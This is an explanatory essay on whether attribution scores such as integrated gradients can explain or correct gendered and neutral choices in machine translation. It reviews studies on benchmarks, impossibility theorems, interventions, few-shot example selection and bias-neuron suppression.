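A language model's prompt can contain more than the source sentence. In a 2025 study of neutral wording, Savoldi and colleagues examined which parts of the prompt influence a model instructed to avoid unnecessary gender. They built the mGeNTE benchmark from European Parliament debates, with 1,500 English sentences each for translation into Italian, Spanish, German and Greek. Half contain a gender cue, such as "he" or "Mrs", and should get a gendered translation. The other half leave gender open and should get a neutral one.

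The five models, all released in 2024, labelled each source sentence as gendered or neutral and then translated it. GPT-4o judged whether the translations were neutral, matching human judgments on 92% of 1,000 checked outputs. The models labelled the sentences well in nearly every case, but they often used gendered forms to translate sentences they had labelled neutral. When the label was neutral, the translation often matched it less than it would by chance. Only Qwen 2.5 72B in Spanish and German and Phi 4 in German did clearly better.

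Savoldi and colleagues looked for the reasons by applying AttnLRP to Qwen's outputs, analysing the label and the translation separately. AttnLRP passes the output's score backwards through the network.

Most of the ten tokens that scored highest for the label came from the part of the prompt that explains when to use each label. Tokens from the source sentence rarely reached the top ten. They did so slightly more often when the sentence contained a gender cue, and were then often words such as "he", "she" and "her". Savoldi and colleagues conclude that Qwen labels sentences accurately without using the source sentence.

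That can't be literally true. The explanation of the task is the same for every sentence, so only the source can make Qwen label one sentence as gendered and the next as neutral. The scores make more sense as a measure of which tokens the model needs in order to write a label at all. Contrasting the two labels would remove much of that shared influence, just as contrasting *la* with *el* removes the reasons for writing an article.

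Savoldi and colleagues also offer a more convincing explanation: Qwen detects gendered words and labels a sentence neutral by default if there are none. If so, the label "neutral" depends on the absence of a word, and an absent word cannot get a score. The same difficulty affects every study of sentences that leave gender open. If a model writes *el* because the source contains no cue for *la*, no source token is responsible, yet normalised scores still add up to 1 and make some token look important.

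The researchers compared correct neutral translations with wrongly gendered ones, using only sentences with open gender that Qwen had labelled as neutral. People had checked whether each translation was gendered. The highest attribution scores for the translations were mainly in the guidelines for neutral language, the explanation of the task and the neutral translations in the worked examples. The label had a similar influence whether the translation was neutral or gendered, so Qwen doesn't seem to use its own label to guide its wording. Forced decoding could test this directly by changing the label to "gendered" and checking whether the translation changes.

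In this second analysis, Savoldi and colleagues left out the source tokens, which always had the highest scores, as expected, because a translation has to convey what the source means. But any words that led Qwen to write a masculine form for "pensioners" or "citizens" are among the tokens they removed.

Contrasting a gendered and a neutral translation of the same sentence would let researchers include the source in the analysis again, because the influence of its general meaning would largely cancel out. The benchmark already contains both versions of every sentence, and Savoldi and colleagues plan to use them in this way. However, the scores would depend on which neutral version the researcher chose, because neutral wording varies a lot. When three professional translators rewrote the same sentences, they all chose the same wording in only 9% to 15% of cases, depending on the language.

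When Savoldi and colleagues removed both the guidelines and the general instruction to act as a translator specialised in gender-neutral language, the models produced the fewest neutral translations. Larger models gained the most from the full prompt, and without either part Llama 3.3 70B did no better than the small models. These results agree with the high scores for the guidelines, but they are firmer evidence because they show directly that the instructions affect how often a model avoids gender.

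## Can an attribution score show what caused a gendered output?

Suppose a model translates a sentence about a woman who is a mechanic and writes *el mecánico*. IG gives "mechanic" a negative score, meaning that the word pushed the choice towards the masculine. It is tempting to conclude that a stereotype about mechanics caused the error, but that conclusion combines three claims:

- The scores correctly divide the difference between the output for the sentence and the output for the baseline.
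- Changing the word "mechanic" would change the gender.
- The model chose the masculine because it associates mechanics with men.

Completeness secures only the claim about division. To see why the other two don't follow, take the earlier toy model of the log-odds of *la* over *el*, with p for "she" and o for "mechanic", and lower its constant from −1 to −4:

L(p, o) = −4 + 3p − 2o + po

The output falls by 3 at both the baseline and the input, so "she" still scores 3.5 and "mechanic" still scores −1.5. But the log-odds for the full sentence drop from 1 to −2, so this model writes *el* where the original wrote *la*. Two models can therefore give every source word the same score and still choose different genders. These two differ only in the constant, the masculine default, which integrated gradients does not score.

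In the new model, a word's score also doesn't show whether removing the word would change the gender. "Mechanic" has a negative score and the output is masculine, but removing the word only raises the log-odds from −2 to −1, so the model still writes *el*.

The claim about a stereotype needs evidence from other sentences. In one model, "nurse" might raise the log-odds of the feminine article. In another, "nurse" might lower them by 2, just as "mechanic" does, because masculine job titles of every kind are more common in the training data. Both models could have identical scores for the sentence about the mechanic, although only the first treats the two jobs differently.

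A model's default gender has to be measured in its output. *Uncertainty Quantification for Evaluating Gender Bias* (2025) assumes that a model should not be certain about gender when the source is ambiguous. Strong confidence in the masculine is then a sign of bias, whichever source words get the highest attribution scores.

### Faithfulness and plausibility

How plausible an explanation looks does not establish whether it is faithful to the model. A chart that highlights "she" next to *la mecánica* looks right to anyone who knows English, even if the model would have written *la* without the pronoun. A chart that highlights "garage" looks wrong, but it is faithful if the model uses that word to choose a gender.

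Hackenbuchner and colleagues compared high-scoring words with the words people had marked, which tests only plausibility. They describe the high-scoring words as influencing or "triggering" the model's choice, but agreement with human readers can't show that those words caused it.

Whether an attribution score is faithful also depends on the question it is used to answer. In the original toy model, the pronoun's score accurately measures its share of the change in output between a blank source and the full sentence, but using it to predict the effect of deleting or swapping the pronoun gives the wrong answer.

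### What the impossibility theorems rule out

An attribution method can divide a model's output among its inputs, but the resulting scores may not predict how the output would change if an input changed. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that this gap exists for a large class of models and methods, including integrated gradients, and not just for toy models.

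The idea is easiest to see in a model with a single input, which is 1 in the example and 0 at the baseline. By completeness, the input's score must be f(1) − f(0), whatever the function does elsewhere. Each of the three functions below consists of straight lines through the listed points and continues in the same direction beyond 1:

| Function | f(0) | f(0.5) | f(1) | Score | Effect of a small increase from 1 |
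|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | Output rises |
| B | 0 | 1.5 | 1 | 1 | Output falls |
| C | 5 | 0.5 | 1 | −4 | Output rises |

A and B have the same score but respond to the increase in opposite ways. A and C are identical from 0.5 upwards, but their scores have opposite signs.

Bilodeau and colleagues prove more generally that for any behaviour near the input and any attribution score, some model has both. Someone who sees only the score therefore can't reliably tell whether raising the input would raise the output, or affect it at all. Any rule for deciding has a sensitivity (how often it detects a real effect) and a specificity (how often it correctly reports that there is none). In the worst case, the two add up to no more than 1, which is what a coin flip achieves.

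The theorem has these conditions:

- The method must satisfy completeness and a form of linearity under which inputs that don't interact get the scores they would get on their own. IG meets both, and so does SHAP, a popular method based on Shapley values.
- The baseline must lie at least partly outside the range of input values that the question is about.
- The possible models must include functions that behave one way near the input and bend elsewhere, as B and C do. ReLU networks of moderate size can do this. Linear models cannot, and for them most attribution methods give the right answer.

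The condition on the baseline matters for gendered translation. With a blank baseline, IG's path in the toy model runs from p = 0 to p = 1 and never reaches p = −1, which stands for "he". The model's output for "he" could be anything without changing the pronoun's score, so the score can't show how swapping in "he" would change the output. If the baseline is instead the same sentence with "he", it lies inside the range in question and the theorem no longer applies. But the pronoun's score is then just the difference between the outputs for the two sentences, so IG adds nothing to a direct comparison of them.

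The theorem describes the worst case, and attribution scores may be more reliable for trained networks than for functions built to mislead. But Bilodeau and colleagues find that scores can mislead even for a simple family of functions, axⁿ − x, with a drawn at random from a normal distribution. For certain baselines, the sign of the score disagrees with the slope at x = 1 in 25% to 50% of cases.

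They also trained ten neural networks on each of eight standard datasets, five containing tables of numbers and three containing images. They checked whether the scores could predict which way to change a feature to raise the output, and whether the output was unusually sensitive to a feature. IG and SHAP were close to random guessing in almost all the tests. The plain gradient and two other local methods did much better on some of the tables, but no method did well on images.

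These experiments are a weaker guide to translation because they used no language models and made only small changes to single pixels or table entries, while swapping "he" for "she" changes a whole embedding at once. In He and colleagues' tests on translation models, damaging words chosen by IG hurt the output more than damaging random words, so the scores contained some information about what those models relied on. The theorem shows that IG's axioms don't provide the guarantee they might seem to, but it doesn't show that the scores are useless for every trained model.

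Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the question precisely and then running the model repeatedly on changed inputs. Suppose that the output can't change faster than the input, and that a researcher wants to know whether changes of up to 5% in ten pixels can move the output by more than 1%. About 20,000 runs on randomly changed inputs would detect such an effect over 90% of the time, and would never report one that didn't exist. By the same formula, a single feature would need only five runs. Testing one pronoun directly therefore takes far fewer runs than testing every combination of words.

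### Changing the source sentence

The simplest intervention is to swap the pronoun, as Manna and colleagues did to compute minimal pair accuracy. A change in the translated gender shows that the pronoun had an effect, but the swap can alter more than gender. In "The mechanic fixed the problem for the editor and she charged a thousand dollars", a model that relies on stereotypes might link "he" to the mechanic and "she" to the editor. The mechanic's gender in the translation could then change, or fail to change, because the model linked the pronoun to a different person.

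Swapping the occupation tests the role of stereotypes more directly. *Automatically Identifying Gender Issues in Machine Translation using Perturbations* (Gonen and Webster, 2020) uses BERT to find real English sentences in which replacing one gender-neutral word for a person with another changes the gender in the French, German, Spanish or Russian translation. If "doctor" becomes masculine and "nurse" feminine in the same sentence, the occupation word must be responsible. However, two occupations can differ in how common they are and how many tokens they have, and either difference could affect the result.

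Masking a word removes everything it contributes to the sentence, so a change in the output may not be due to gender. Without "mechanic", for example, the sentence has no occupation to translate, and "she" has no noun to refer to. The masked sentence may also be unlike those the model was trained on, and a second gender cue such as "her" can hide the effect of masking the first.

Vamvas and Sennrich (2021), in *Contrastive Conditioning for Assessing Disambiguation in MT*, keep the translation fixed and change the source instead. Suppose a model has written *el mecánico* for a mechanic whom the source calls "she". A researcher could add "female" or "male" before "mechanic" in the source and compute how probable the same translation is in each case. If it is far more probable with "male", the translation expresses the wrong gender.

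The method needs probabilities, but no human translation or access to the model's weights. It shows which version of the source fits the translation better, according to the model that computes the probabilities. It doesn't identify which word in the original sentence led to the error. The added cue also changes the sentence, and a phrase such as "female mechanic" may have been rare in the training data.

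Tests that compare probabilities for ready-made translations show only which of those translations is more probable, and the system might produce neither, as Müller, Rios and colleagues point out in *A Large-Scale Test Set for the Evaluation of Context-Aware Pronoun Translation* (2018). The model also receives the given translation as its prefix, whereas in normal use it continues from its own earlier choices.

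### Changing the model's internal state

Researchers can also intervene inside the model. In *Screening Gender Transfer in Neural Machine Translation*, Wisniewski, Zhu and colleagues (2021) studied a French-to-English Transformer using 3,394 sentences of the form *L'actrice a terminé son travail* ("The actress has finished her work"). French *son* can mean "his" or "her", so the model has to get the gender from the subject.

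The first step was to train simple classifiers, known as probes, to predict the subject's gender from the model's internal vector for one word. Probes were about 90% accurate on the vector for *son* in the last three encoder layers. Even on the vector for the full stop, they reached 86% in the last layer, because the encoder had spread the gender information over the whole sentence.

They then replaced the vector for *son* at the end of the encoder and let the model translate as usual. The replacement came from a sentence about a male postman, a sentence about a female pharmacist, or an average over all the sentences.

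| Vector for *son* | "Her" | "His" | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 13.4% | 57.1% | 29.5% |
| Feminine | 17.3% | 56.8% | 25.9% |
| Average | 13.2% | 57.4% | 29.4% |
| Masculine | 13.8% | 57.0% | 29.2% |

The change had little effect, even though the vector contained the subject's gender. A successful probe therefore shows that information is present, but not that the model uses it. The small effect shows that the model didn't depend heavily on this one position. Gender information may still matter, because the vectors for the other words also contained it. The replacement can also disturb the translation, since a vector from a sentence about a pharmacist contains more than gender, and a feminine *son* may never occur beside a masculine subject in normal use.

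In a later study, Wisniewski, Zhu and colleagues (2022), in *Analyzing Gender Translation Errors to Identify Information Flows*, left the internal vectors alone and measured the masculine default. They trained a language model on the English half of the same training data, so it could continue "The baker has finished" but never saw a French source. They compared its probabilities with those of the translation model. These averages are for subjects whose French article and noun both show gender:

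| What the model could see | "His" | "Her" |
|---|---|---|
| English prefix only | 0.158 | 0.022 |
| English prefix and a masculine French subject | 0.589 | 0.037 |
| English prefix and a feminine French subject | 0.278 | 0.216 |

Without a source, "his" was about seven times as probable as "her". A feminine source reduced that to 1.3 times, mostly by making "her" ten times as probable. The translation model clearly used the feminine subject, but on average it still favoured "his". Scores for the source words could show how strongly they raised the probability of "her", but not the existing preference for "his". The comparison isn't exact, because the figure without a source came from a separately trained language model, which may not have the same default as the translation model's decoder.

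The 2022 study also suggests that stereotypes may not explain every masculine error. When a feminine French job title was common enough to be a single token, "her" was more probable than "his" (0.315 against 0.232). When the title was split into four or more tokens, "his" was more probable (0.289 against 0.176). Tokenizers split rare words into more tokens, so the model may choose the wrong pronoun because it learned too little about the word, regardless of what it associates with the job.

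The masculine default originates in training. Wisniewski and colleagues argue that the model can often predict "his" without using the source sentence, so masculine examples do little to teach it the link between the French subject and the English pronoun. An attribution score for a word in one sentence could not reveal that kind of cause.

### A case where researchers checked the scores

In *Voice, Bias, and Coreference*, Conti and colleagues checked attribution scores by masking the highest-scoring 1% to 20% of the audio features and recording whether the word that refers to the speaker changed gender. The scores came from contrastive masking, not integrated gradients.

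With the main model, a Transformer, the gendered word flipped in 40.7% of the Spanish examples, 46.8% of the French and 37.0% of the Italian. The Conformer models had similar rates, from 41% to 45%. These rates are averages over feminine and masculine words, and as described earlier, the feminine words flipped far more often.

Conti and colleagues based most of their further analysis on the examples that flipped, because the masking had shown that the highlighted features mattered in them. "I" was the highest-scoring word in 36% to 46% of those examples, compared with 25% to 33% of all examples. The word has no gender in English, but it carries the sound of the speaker's voice and refers to the person whose gender the model has to mark. The Transformer seems to use it much as a text model uses "she". The Conformers relied less on words such as "I" and "my", which scored highest in 15% to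 20% of their flipped examples, compared with 43% to 54% for the Transformer.

A flip shows that the masked features mattered as a group, but not that "I" was the decisive part, since those features could include sound from other words. Masking only "I" and comparing the result with masking only another word of the same length would test that directly. The researchers also don't rule out a role for pitch. The highest scores were for formants, the resonances that distinguish one vowel from another, but 99.9% of the Transformer's flips involved masking at least one feature in the pitch range.

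That leaves 53% to 63% of examples in which the gender never changed. There are several possible reasons:

- The decoder may have preferred the form without any help from the audio.
- The speaker's voice is present in every word, so the unmasked audio may have contained enough evidence.
- The masking may have weakened the preference without reversing it.
- The scores may have highlighted the wrong features.

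The decoder's own bias toward masculine forms probably explains many of the masculine translations. Without information from the encoder, the Transformer's decoder assigned the masculine form 85% to 88% of the combined probability of the masculine and feminine forms for words that the full model translated as masculine, compared with 58% to 71% for words that it translated as feminine.

After masking, 33% to 48% of the feminine words stayed feminine. The decoder's own preference can't account for all of these, because the decoder alone preferred the feminine form for only 22% to 30% of feminine words. In the remaining cases, either the gender evidence survived the masking or the attribution scores failed to identify it. Flip rates can't distinguish these possibilities, but the change in the relative probability of the two forms would at least show whether the masking had a partial effect.

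The study also tested whether the model simply gives each word the gender it has most often in the training data. Among the words the Transformer made feminine, 86% to 92% were more common in the masculine in that data, so its feminine choices didn't come from associations with individual words. The masculine preference looks more like a general default that the sound of the voice can override.

### Stereotypes and factual gender share neurons

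Even if swapping an occupation changes the gender in the output, it isn't always clear what kind of knowledge the model used. *GKnow* (Veloso and Schütze, 2026) distinguishes factual gender, which is part of a word's meaning ("woman" and "she"), from stereotypical gender, which is only a social association ("nurse" and "she"). It examines both in two English language models, Llama-3.1-8B and Olmo-7B.

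In one experiment, researchers looked for circuits, the parts of a network and the connections between them that carry out a particular task. They used a version of IG that scores connections instead of input words, and kept the smallest circuit that recovered at least 80% of the model's behaviour. In Llama, the circuit for inferring gender from a stereotype could fully reproduce the model's performance at inferring gender from a pronoun such as "she".

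In another experiment, they used IG to find the neurons that contributed most to stereotypical predictions, then switched them off. These are the results for the top 50 neurons in Llama:

| Type of prompt | Probability of expected answer, before | After | Model prefers expected answer, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stereotypical | 67.7% | 47.0% | 79% | 53% |
| Factual | 91.5% | 79.9% | 100% | 90% |

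The decline on stereotypical prompts looks like progress because the expected answer there is the stereotype, but the model also lost some of its ability to infer gender correctly. A test of only stereotypical prompts would have missed this loss. Stereotypical predictions fell further than factual ones, which suggests that the overlap is large but not complete.

Veloso and Schütze didn't test translation, and they note that their results may not carry over to languages with grammatical gender. Still, the experiment shows why scores for source words can't separate factual gender from stereotypes. A word's score combines everything the word contributes through all neurons. "Actress" and "nurse" could each have a score of 2 for a feminine article, although only "actress" specifies a woman, so the researcher has to supply that distinction. For a word such as "mother", which has both a factual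 gender and strong stereotypes, a single score can't show how much each contributed.

### How to support a causal claim

IG can help a researcher decide which words to test, but the evidence for a cause has to come from the tests. A study could proceed as follows:

1. State the claim as a comparison. "The model wrote *la* because of 'she'" becomes "If the source said 'he', the model would prefer *el* to *la*."
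2. Compute signed scores for the log-ratio of the two forms at the first token where they differ, and report the log-ratio at the baseline.
3. Swap the high-scoring words one at a time, keep the prefix fixed and record the change in the log-ratio. Then let the model translate each changed sentence freely, to see whether the gender changes in practice.
4. Change some low-scoring words of the same grammatical class in the same way. If they matter just as much, the scores haven't located the cause.
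5. If a swap has little effect, look for other cues to the same person's gender and change them all together.
6. To test for a stereotype, put many occupations into the same sentence, matched for frequency and number of tokens. The log-ratio should follow an independent measure of the stereotype, such as employment statistics or people's ratings. If it favours the masculine about equally for every occupation, a default is the better explanation.
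7. To make a claim about the model's internal workings, replace the representations at several positions as well as at one, because gender information may be present in all of them. Check that the rest of the translation stays intact.
8. Report the results for masculine and feminine outputs separately, and include the sentences in which nothing changed.

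## Can attribution scores help to correct gender errors?

A pronoun's score might help researchers choose examples from which a model can learn, even though it doesn't show why a translation went wrong. Attanasio and colleagues tried this with Flan-T5 and mT0. They expected the models to benefit most from correct translations of sentences in which the models normally make little use of the pronoun.

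### Choosing examples by the pronoun's score

The method has five steps:

1. Have the model translate the WinoMT sentences, and use IG to score how much the English pronoun contributed to each translated occupation.
2. Collect the sentences with the lowest pronoun scores.
3. Draw four sentences from this pool, with women and men in both stereotypical and anti-stereotypical occupations.
4. Have people translate the four sentences with the correct genders.
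5. Put the four sentences and their translations in the prompt, ahead of each new sentence to translate.

This is called few-shot prompting, and it leaves the model's weights unchanged. The researchers wrote the translations themselves.

Each example also has to give a gender to the person the pronoun doesn't refer to, such as the editor. Attanasio and colleagues tried making this person always feminine, always masculine, or randomly one or the other. For comparison, they drew four WinoMT sentences at random, with the same balance of groups, and chose this person's gender at random.

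These are their main results for Flan-T5. ΔG is the gap in performance between men and women, and ΔS is the gap between stereotypical and anti-stereotypical sentences.

| Language | Examples in the prompt | Accuracy | ΔG | ΔS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | None | 65.1% | 7.2 | 35.1 |
| | Random | 68.9% | 4.1 | 22.2 |
| | Low pronoun score | 72.2% | 2.1 | 19.6 |
| German | None | 67.5% | 2.3 | −1.2 |
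| | Random | 67.4% | 5.5 | 24.4 |
| | Low pronoun score | 69.8% | 2.3 | −10.4 |

In Spanish, random examples account for 3.8 of the 7.1 points gained, so the use of attribution scores could account for at most 3.3. The German gain was smaller, and ΔS moved further from 0 because the model now did better on anti-stereotypical sentences than on stereotypical ones. mT0 couldn't use the examples in German, and almost always wrote in another language or wrote nothing.

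The selected examples didn't help every occupation in Spanish. On a scale where 1 is the largest possible gap in favour of men, ΔG fell from 0.41 to 0.17 for appraisers and from 0.56 to 0.41 for therapists. But it rose from 0.38 to 0.70 for farmers, and from 0.17 to 0.56 for veterinarians, advisors, residents and teenagers. The last four have identical figures, probably because each was calculated from only a few sentences.

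Attanasio and colleagues also counted 235 corrected genders in anti-stereotypical sentences and 80 in stereotypical ones, or 315 in total. A gain of 7.1 points is about 276 of the 3,888 sentences, so the examples probably introduced some new errors too.

The correct gender doesn't guarantee a good translation. With the selected examples, Flan-T5 changed *el mecánico* to *la mecánica* in the sentence about the mechanic and the editor, but it translated "charged" as *cobrara*, a subjunctive, where Spanish needs *cobró*. The verb in its original translation was also wrong. The researchers measured general translation quality only without examples.

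### Did the pronoun scores produce the gain?

The main comparison changes two things at once. The random examples give the second person a random gender, while the selected examples use whichever of the three rules worked best: feminine in Spanish and masculine in German. The full results make a fairer comparison possible:

| Accuracy | Flan-T5, Spanish | Flan-T5, German | mT0, Spanish |
|---|---|---|---|
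| No examples | 65.6% | 67.5% | 51.9% |
| Random sentences, second person random | 68.9% | 67.4% | 46.6% |
| Selected sentences, second person random | 68.7% | 64.5% | 60.6% |
| Selected sentences, second person feminine | 72.2% | 65.1% | 60.8% |
| Selected sentences, second person masculine | 70.3% | 69.8% | 58.2% |

(The paper gives both 65.1% and 65.6% for Flan-T5 in Spanish without examples.)

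When the second person's gender is random in both sets of examples, selecting sentences by pronoun score does not improve Flan-T5's accuracy, which is 0.2 points lower in Spanish and 2.9 points lower in German. The gain in the main results may therefore come from the second person's gender, or from picking the best of three results on the test sentences.

The feminine rule was best in Spanish but did worse than no examples in German, so no one could have known the best rule in advance. The masculine rule improved accuracy in both languages, but its examples make every person of unstated gender masculine, which could strengthen the default that the method is supposed to weaken. WinoMT wouldn't detect this, because it checks only the person the pronoun refers to.

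The feminine rule could also raise accuracy without teaching the model to use the pronoun. If the pronoun refers to a woman in two of the four examples, six of the eight people in the Spanish translations have feminine forms under this rule, compared with two under the masculine rule. Flan-T5 may just have become more likely to write feminine forms. The minimal pairs that Manna and colleagues used could test this, because they require the right gender for both "he" and "she".

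mT0 provides better evidence for the pronoun scores. With a random gender for the second person in both cases, the selected sentences gave an accuracy 14 points higher than the random ones. But the random sentences also lowered accuracy by 5.3 points compared with no examples, so part of the difference may come from an unlucky draw.

### Four examples from the test set

The reported results don't show how much accuracy would vary with a different set of four sentences. To test significance, Attanasio and colleagues repeatedly sampled 30% of the test sentences and compared the accuracy of the translations. This shows that the difference between the two prompts is unlikely to depend on which test sentences they used, but other low-scoring sentences might not work as well as these four. Comparing many random sets with many selected sets would show whether they do.

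They also reported no alternative except random choice. Another obvious method is to choose sentences in which the model gets the gender wrong, which requires no gradients. They used 117 hours on A100 graphics cards to compute attribution scores and 53 hours to translate, so the scores would need to work better than this method to justify the extra computation.

Computing pronoun scores doesn't require knowing the correct gender, so they could help to find examples in unlabelled text. This study still used gender labels to balance its examples. A further check would be to choose the sentences with the highest pronoun scores, which should help less if low scores identify the most useful examples.

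The result may also depend on where the random sentences came from. A sentence has a pronoun score only if the researchers' dictionary matched the translated occupation, so the selected sentences come from cases where the model used the expected noun. If the random sentences came from the whole test set, the two groups differed in more than their pronoun scores.

All the examples came from WinoMT, so they share sentence patterns and occupations with the test. In one sentence, Flan-T5 translated "the clerk" as *el secretario* ("the secretary") without the examples and as *la empleada* ("the employee") with them. Attanasio and colleagues attribute the better noun to the presence of "clerk" in the examples. Removing the four example sentences from the test would hardly change the accuracy, but it wouldn't remove this overlap. A test on natural sentences with other occupations would show whether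 the improvement carries over.

### Steering a model with attribution scores

Later studies, such as those by Conti et al. and Savoldi et al., used attribution to examine how translation models choose gendered or neutral forms. No study from 2025 or 2026 seems to have used IG to correct those choices, but researchers have used it to change how language models behave in other tasks.

Nguyen, Prasad and colleagues (2025), in *GRAINS*, use IG to build steering vectors, which are lists of numbers added to a model's internal state while it writes. They start with 50 examples, each with a preferred and a dispreferred answer, such as a true statement and a common myth. The method then works as follows:

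1. IG explains the log-probability of the preferred answer minus that of the dispreferred one. Adding up the signed scores gives one number per input token.
2. For text, the researchers select the three tokens that most favour the preferred answer and the three that most favour the other.
3. They mask each group separately and record how the model's internal state changes in every layer.
4. Principal component analysis finds the main direction of these changes across the 50 examples. Subtracting the direction for the second group from that for the first gives one vector per layer.
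5. As the model writes, the program adds a multiple of each vector to the internal state and rescales the result to its original length.

The attribution happens only once, so steering slows the model by less than 4%. Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy rose from 34.2% to 47.4% on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods, and stayed at about 69% on MMLU, a test of general knowledge.

Nguyen and colleagues also tested whether it mattered which tokens they masked. Across three tests of truthfulness, toxicity and faithfulness to a given text, average accuracy was 52.8% with randomly chosen tokens, 55.4% with tokens chosen by the plain gradient and 59.8% with IG. Without steering, it was 50% or 51%, depending on which of the paper's two starting scores for the toxicity test is used. Most of the improvement depended on the attribution scores. This is cleaner evidence than the few-shot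 experiment because only the choice of tokens changed. It also shows that rough scores can be useful, since the researchers used only five integration steps for these models.

They did not test translation or gender bias. To apply the method to the mechanic, a researcher could make *la* the preferred article after "she" and *el* the preferred one after "he". But the vector is the same for every input, so if all 50 examples were about women, it might push every translation towards the feminine and cause errors for men. With examples of both genders, the vector would have to make the model follow the pronoun in each sentence. It is an open question whether a single vector can do this.

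### Suppressing the neurons behind a bias

Another approach applies IG to neurons instead of words. *The Devil is in the Neurons* (2024) describes a method called *integrated gap gradients*. It raises a neuron's activation from 0 to its normal value and adds up the gradients of the gap between two probabilities, such as those of "women" and "men". Researchers then suppress the neurons that contribute most to the gap.

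Gamboa, Feng and Lee (2026), in *Social Bias Neurons in Multilingual Language Models*, used gradient-based attribution scores to select neurons in three models, which they tested in English, Chinese, German and Filipino. Setting these neurons to zero lowered a bias score covering gender and six other categories by 85% in Llama-3.1-8B, 26% in Olmo-3-7B and 22% in Gemma-3-4B. Zeroing neurons chosen without gradients lowered it by only 1% to 20%. The score comes from questions that lack the information needed to answer them, so the correct answer is always "unknown". A translator working into Spanish usually can't avoid choosing a gender so easily, and the correct gender is known when the source text uses "she".

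Lin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Bi-directional Bias Attribution*, hold selected neurons just before the model's output at a constant value. In one test, Llama-3.1-8B filled in the missing pronoun in WinoBias sentences. It originally chose the stereotypical pronoun 62.6% of the time, and the better of two versions of the method reduced this to 50.5%. On StereoSet, another stereotype test, changing neurons chosen by IG reduced gender bias more than changing random ones.

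An even split makes sense when the pronoun is missing, but not when the source contains it. One of Lin and colleagues' two formal goals is that a model's output should stay about the same when only the demographic information in the prompt changes. A translation model that fully met this goal would write the same article for "he" and "she", so it would fail every minimal pair. In practice, the method lost much less useful information, lowering Llama's accuracy from 91.2% to about 89% on questions about gender, nationality and religion that contained the answer.

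The damage was clearer when Veloso and Schütze switched off the 50 Llama neurons most involved in stereotypical predictions. On factual prompts, the probability of the wrong gender rose from 7.2% to 12.4%. On stereotypical prompts, the probability of the opposite gender fell from 28.9% to 23.8%, while that of neutral words such as "they" and "person" rose from 3.4% to 29.2%. The shift to neutral words may be a good result in English, but Spanish often has no equally simple neutral form for an occupation.

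Attribution-based corrections also have to compete with ordinary training. In the tests by Manna and colleagues, TowerInstruct's instruction training used no attribution scores but raised accuracy for women in anti-stereotypical jobs from 8.4% to 40.9%, with a smaller loss of accuracy for men.
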